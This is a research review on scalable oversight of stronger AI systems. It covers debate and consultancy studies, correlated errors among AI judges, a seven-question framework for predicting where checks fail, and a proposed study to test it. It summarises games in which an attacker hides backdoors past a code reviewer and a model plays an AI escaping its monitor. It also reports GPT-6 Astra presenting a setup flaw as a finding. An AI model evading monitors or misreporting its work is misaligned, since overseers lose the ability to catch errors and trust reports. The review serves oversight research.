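Debate experiments have compared two kinds of disadvantage for the judge. In some, the judge can't see a text that the debaters can, so a debater can settle a point by quoting it. In others, the judge sees everything but is less skilled at the task than the debaters. An overseer of a stronger AI system often has the second disadvantage, which quoting a text won't fix.

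Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Elasky and colleagues note that debate beat consultancy in several studies that hid texts from the judges, but that its advantage shrank when judges could read the texts. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on stronger models' work in mathematics, coding, logic and tasks involving images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

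Elasky and colleagues studied skill gaps between models using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In consultancy, a stronger model proposed and defended an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Debate added a critic, which first agreed or disagreed with the answer and then argued its case. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

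| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

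The two smallest changes could be due to chance, and a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points without much change in false rejections.

Every stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that didn't predict where debate would help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. The small gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% when it had a critic. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

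In 94–99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate. One good critique may therefore be enough for a single verdict.

Cooperation may also work better than debate for some questions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let two AI advisers change their minds and look for the exact point on which they disagreed. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. In this setting, the advisers start with different answers, one of which is right, so 49.2% is about what guessing would give. But the method assumes the advisers are trying to be truthful. If both settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it.

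### What help does for human judges

Debate has helped people in at least one recent experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. When Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns each, the share of people choosing the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help.

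About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, so some of the gain came from correcting misconceptions. The debates could also supply facts that people didn't know, so the result is weaker evidence about gaps in skill. More than 40% of the final answers were still wrong. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could also be chance.

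In practice, people often know which answer is the AI system's own before they judge it, and they know that the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple kinds of help under these conditions, using questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The AI's own answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to an AI system. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the AI's answers. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both sides. The arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall, though people who read them did better than the others on questions the AI got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges.

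People had much more time in the second study. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check it. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. Ten people who had no AI help got 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

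The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The help was also poor, which probably mattered too, since experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction. The AI models in both studies are old, and a better critic might have helped more. Still, a fair test of any assistance should compare it with simply accepting the AI's answer, which neither group in the second study beat.

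### Judges that make the same mistakes

An AI judge is most useful when it notices mistakes that the producer missed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Their measure builds on a simpler one:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

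Here two models "agree" on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, they are 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. When one of them is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent. Goel and colleagues' own measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

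In one study, nine AI judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

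Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Newer models may not follow this trend, but if they do, AI judges are likely to become less independent as they improve.

Later work has mostly measured errors that judges share with one another, like those that limited the benefit of voting in Iyengar's maths test. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that such a panel is worth gives

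10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models from seven families were worth only about two independent judges, and that the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Using a different type of AI judge may not avoid shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judging model.

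AI judges can also prefer AI writing for reasons unrelated to shared mistakes. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. An AI judge gave those reviews 310 for overall usefulness on a chess-style rating scale, and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find which mistakes they share, before relying on their votes. Elasky and colleagues suggest a similar trial for critics, to test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic reports. An overseer could include planted errors in either test. But the overseer must already know the right answers to the trial questions, so those questions may be easier than the work the overseer needs help with.

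## Predicting where oversight will fail

Before giving an AI system a new kind of work, an overseer can estimate from seven features of the work how likely the checks are to fail. This estimate is less precise than a trial with known answers, but it takes much less preparation and works even when nobody knows the right answers.

The answers can be very different for two jobs at the same hospital. In one, an AI system draws up next month's rota for 40 nurses. In the other, it advises the board on whether to open a new ward.

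| Question | Nurses' rota | Advice on a new ward |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output carry a certificate? | Yes, the rota itself | No |
| How long is the specification beside the output? | One page of rules for a month of shifts | Nobody has written a full one |
| Does correctness depend on unseen inputs or surroundings? | A little, since nurses fall ill | Yes, on future patients, staff and budgets |
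| Do verdicts repeat, and do experts agree? | Yes | Often not |
| Can a reviewer pin a mistake to one place? | Yes, such as a nurse with two shifts at once | Sometimes, such as a wrong figure |
| What does a check cost, and how long does it take? | Almost nothing, under a second | A lot, and perhaps years |
| Can planted errors measure the check? | Yes, by swapping shifts | Only for errors of fact |

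Whether an output comes with a certificate matters most in predicting where oversight will fail. Anyone can compare a certificate such as a rota with the rules without knowing how to make one, so a more capable producer is no harder to check. Without a certificate, the overseer has to judge the work itself, and wrong outputs should get through more often as the producer becomes more capable relative to the overseer.

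A certificate confirms only what the specification requires, so someone must be able to review the specification. If it is nearly as long as the output, reviewing it may be no easier than reviewing the output, and mistakes are likely to turn up in the specification instead. A short request can also hide a missing specification. A hospital board can ask "Should we open a new ward?" in six words, but it would need many pages to set out what makes one answer better than another.

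If correctness depends on inputs or surroundings the overseer hasn't seen, the overseer should expect some outputs to pass every check and fail later. Reruns can deal with a test whose results vary, but if experts still disagree after discussing a case, there is no settled list of wrong outputs, so nobody can measure the false acceptance rate.

How much AI helpers will add to oversight can usually be predicted from whether a reviewer can pin a mistake to one place. If an AI critic reports that a schedule double-books a nurse, the overseer can confirm it in seconds. But advice about a hospital ward might be bad because it gives slightly too much weight to each of ten considerations. A critic then can't point to a single wrong step, and a debate can't narrow the disagreement down to one.

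The resources a check requires affect how much work anyone checks, and the delay before its result affects how soon the overseer learns from mistakes. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Proposing it takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Overseers can expect a warning that a check is bad if they can plant errors to test it, but not otherwise. Being able to plant errors doesn't improve the check itself. Nobody can plant a bad judgement about the ward unless the experts already agree that it is bad.

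One bad answer to these questions can outweigh several good ones. If the rota's rules don't require a children's nurse on every night shift, even a perfect check will accept a dangerous rota. The overseer also has to ask whether the AI system was trained or selected to pass the check, because in any domain that can raise the share of accepted work that is wrong.

### What AI can learn and what people can oversee

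Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI to do a task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

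AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn, because it determines how far a system can practise. To practise, the system must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

These accounts overlap with the seven questions, but a task can be good for training and still be hard to oversee, because training can use problems that someone has already solved. Wei points out that an answer key makes any competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do much the same for coding problems. But an overseer often needs help with work that has no answer key. A model can practise on thousands of solved problems and then submit a prose proof of something new, which may take an expert weeks to judge.

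Training can also tolerate errors that an overseer can't. A reward that is usually right can improve a model on average, but an overseer who accepts one bad security fix leaves a hole in the software. Ranking solutions helps training a good deal, but it matters less to an overseer who only has to accept or reject one.

Wei compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of finding it, but an overseer cares more about the skill that checking takes. By Wei's standard, adding two 900-digit numbers is about as hard to verify as to solve. An overseer can still check the sum easily, because any computer can redo the addition.

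The worst case for an overseer may be a task whose check is good enough to make AI much better at it, but not good enough to catch the remaining mistakes. Writing large programs, which are checked with tests, seems to be such a task. Policy advice lacks a good check, which makes oversight harder but probably also slows training, so the capability gap between AI and its overseers may stay smaller for longer. This is a guess, because skills that a model learns on other tasks may carry over to policy advice.

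Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, also explains AI's progress by the quality of the feedback, and treats code as unusually checkable. Programming languages have strict grammar, a compiler can often trace an error to a particular line, and the parts of a program mean much the same wherever they appear. Zhao sorts tasks into five levels:

| Level | Feedback | Zhao's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The halting problem |
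| 1 | Adversarial: the target shifts as the learner adapts | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Noisy | Spam detection |
| 3 | Indirect: wrong answers eventually fail, but nothing confirms right ones | Program testing |
| 4 | Direct: every output gets an immediate, certain verdict | Compilation, formal proof checking |

Code looks easy to check here because Zhao compares it mainly with images and ordinary language. It looks harder to check when compared with formal proofs, and Zhao places testing a program and checking a proof at different levels. Even level 3 overrates testing, since a wrong program fails only if some test uses an input that triggers the error and the oracle recognises the output as wrong.

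The claim about parts is also weaker for large projects. Zhao's example is a sorting function that behaves the same in a web server as anywhere else, provided it has no side effects and shares no stored information with other code. Changes to a large codebase often break such conditions. A small example is the Django patch that updated one function but not another that relied on it.

The levels are only a rough guide. The halting problem seems misplaced at level 0, because running a program that halts eventually shows that it halts. But Zhao's advice to classify a task before spending money on it is sensible. Level 1 is also a useful warning to overseers, because a producer trained against a check also adapts to it.

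### Is the real divide about specifications?

Someone could object that the real divide is between work with a complete formal specification and work without one, not between mathematics and software. Experts struggled to judge Masullo's 940-page mathematics draft, while researchers proved much of the CompCert software correct. In SWE-Proof, a verifier and a correct formal specification also helped Claude Opus 4.8 solve more coding problems.

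An overseer who has a specification for a program also needs either a proof that the program meets it or a way to check each output as the program produces it. Checking outputs is easy for sorting, because the program can check every list it sorts and stop if something is wrong. A program that must never reveal a password is harder to protect this way, because the password may already be out by the time a check detects the leak.

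Knowing whether a task is mathematics or software still helps predict whether it has a usable specification, because theorems usually have short, fixed statements, while software requirements are often long and keep changing. But an overseer also needs to examine the specification itself. A Lean theorem that needs thousands of lines of new definitions should worry them more than a compression program that has to follow a published standard.

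### How the capability gap affects four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the AI system being overseen becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy by talking and voting.
- In Debate, two models defend opposite answers for three rounds, and a judge chooses between them.
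- In Backdoor Code, an attacker hides a fault in a short program. The program must still pass its original tests, give a wrong output on an input the attacker chooses, and get past a reviewer.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded.

Models played both roles against one another. Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with separate ratings for attacking and overseeing. If the attacker's rating in a game is A and the overseer's is O, then

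chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, and one time in 11 against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how each rating changed with a model's general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences.

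Oversight can also be done in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's game ratings as both overseer and attacker, and that the overseer's rating is 400 points higher when the two models are equally able. If the final attacker is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, a single stage succeeds 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them gives two stages that each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together. With three stages, the overall rate falls to 56%. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, adding a second stage lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%.

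The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the monitor, hardly affects the attacker | 9.4% |

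These figures were calculated from fitted lines, not observed, so they are less alarming than they look. The judge in Debate could get about 50% by guessing, so 51.7% is little better than chance.

The low rate in Wargames is probably due to rules that favoured the attacker from the start rather than to attackers becoming more capable, since their ratings barely changed with general ability. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better at getting past the reviewer than those of weaker attackers. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest reviewers, so the 10.0% appears to come from extending the lines beyond the games that Engels and colleagues observed.

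The games show that the same gap in general ability can matter much more in one task than in another. But they differ in too many ways for us to tell which features are responsible, and most of them don't resemble checking a finished piece of work.

### When a stronger verifier helps

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a check that takes very little compute. One model answers a question, and a second reads the answer without solving the problem. The check measures how low a probability the second model assigns to each word of the answer. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which suggests the answer may be wrong.

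The check's score was how often a wrong answer looked more surprising than a right one, and guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the check averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

A more accurate verifier didn't always help. On MMLU, the score had almost no correlation with how much more accurate the verifier was than the producer (0.12). Some of the best results came from pairing models of the same size from different developers, perhaps because they made different mistakes. On TriviaQA, where models have to supply facts themselves, a larger difference in accuracy was correlated with a better check (0.63). The school maths problems in GSM8K showed no clear trend.

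Gorbett and Jana conclude that oversight doesn't always need a more capable supervisor. That is true of their check on MMLU, but the verifier was at least as accurate as the producer in every pair they tested. They did not test the case where the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees.

The GSM8K results are a warning for that overseer. The surprise check scored only 0.62 on these problems, while having the verifier solve each problem itself and compare answers scored 0.90. That second method is much less useful when the verifier can't do the work itself. All the models were small, and none of the tasks involved long proofs or programs.

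### Epoch AI's study of real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own office work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got one attempt at each task, no help, and about as much background as a new employee would get.

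In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people graded AI models' work by the standards Epoch sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. That average leaves out one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

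Newer versions of both models took part in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though neither met the employee standard. The scores differed this much even though the two models were nearly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

An overseer who saw only the benchmark index would have expected work of similar quality from both models and might have checked it equally closely. But the 17-point difference is based on a small number of tasks. If the November round also had 11 tasks, weighted equally, failing one completely would lower a model's score by nine points.

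The study also measured how well models did the work, not how well a weaker overseer could judge it. But it found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so an overseer who relied on a model to grade its own open-ended work could accept the worse version.

### Scores for seven domains

The scores below are the author's judgments on the seven questions, not measurements. An answer gets two points if it favours the overseer, one if it is mixed, and zero if it makes mistakes more likely to go undetected.

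| Domain | Certificate | Short specification | Nothing unseen | Agreement | Mistakes in one place | Cheap, fast check | Planted errors useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Contest programming | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Prose proof | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Changes to large codebases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
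| Security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| AI research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Formal proof loses a point because nobody could plant enough errors to show that a kernel accepts fewer than one wrong proof in a million. Contest programming scores slightly higher than prose proof, which supports the objection that the subject isn't what matters. A contest problem has a short description and a stated range of inputs, and one failing input proves a solution wrong. But the one-point difference is too small to mean much, and giving the certificate more weight could reverse the order.

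The security score is for the claim that a system has no serious holes. It is much easier to check the claim that a system does have one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A working attack is a certificate that the hole exists, because anyone can run it. Finding nothing would have been weak evidence that Firefox was safe. Security has the same total as changes to large codebases, which probably makes it look too good, because attackers look for the one case that nobody checked.

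In AI research, an overseer may be able to rerun an experiment, but that can be expensive and can repeat the original mistake. During one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Rerunning the experiment with the same setting would probably have produced the same result. Someone had to recognise the flaw in the setup, though it is easy to describe once seen.

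Policy advice scores lowest because people can disagree about the goal as well as the facts, and because the results may take years to appear. The facts also take time to check, and Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. RAND, a US policy research organisation, reports that expert grading is expensive and slow, which makes it hard to evaluate language models on a large scale, and that traditional automatic measures fail on open-ended tasks. RAND was writing about evaluating models in general, but policy advice is very open-ended.

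### A study that could prove the scores wrong

In domains with lower total scores, a weaker overseer should accept more wrong outputs at the same capability gap, and the number it accepts should rise faster as the gap grows.

To test a prediction about where oversight will fail, researchers would need outputs whose correctness they could establish by a method the overseer didn't have. For prose proofs, that method could be a complete Lean version of the same argument. For code changes, it could be a carefully reviewed formal specification, and for security, a set of real vulnerabilities known only to the researchers. For AI research, researchers would need new experiments by an independent team.

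People who hadn't seen any results would first score each domain. One group of overseers would then judge work from every domain, with equal time and help from AI critics. Half the outputs in each domain should be wrong, so the domains are comparable. The researchers should also compare false acceptance rates at the same false rejection rate, say 10%. Otherwise an overseer could look good in one domain just by rejecting nearly everything.

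The capability gap between a model and its overseer needs to be measured separately in each domain. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Two models with similar overall ratings can therefore have different capability gaps with the same overseer, depending on the task.

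With 200 wrong outputs per domain, each false acceptance rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. But seven domains are too few for a convincing test. Even if the scores were unrelated to the false acceptance rates, their rank correlation would be about 0.71 or higher roughly one time in 20. With 20 domains, that threshold would fall to about 0.38.

The researchers could learn more by changing one feature at a time. They could give half the overseers a certificate and the other half the same output without one. If certificates made no difference, the main assumption behind the scores would be wrong. They could also compare mathematical and software tasks whose specifications were equally short and complete. The objection about specifications would be wrong if overseers still did much worse on the software.

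Policy advice would be the hardest domain to include. Researchers could use forecasts whose outcomes are now known, or programmes later tested in randomised trials, but these are the parts of policy with the clearest answers. Overseers might judge them well and still be poor judges of less clear-cut questions, such as whether to open a hospital ward.

Engels and colleagues came fairly close to this design, but they didn't score the features of their games in advance. Gorbett and Jana compared several kinds of question, though never with a weaker verifier. Elasky and colleagues used weaker judges and found that debate helped some of them, but they studied only code and logic puzzles. None of these studies tests the seven scores, and it is unclear whether any other study has.
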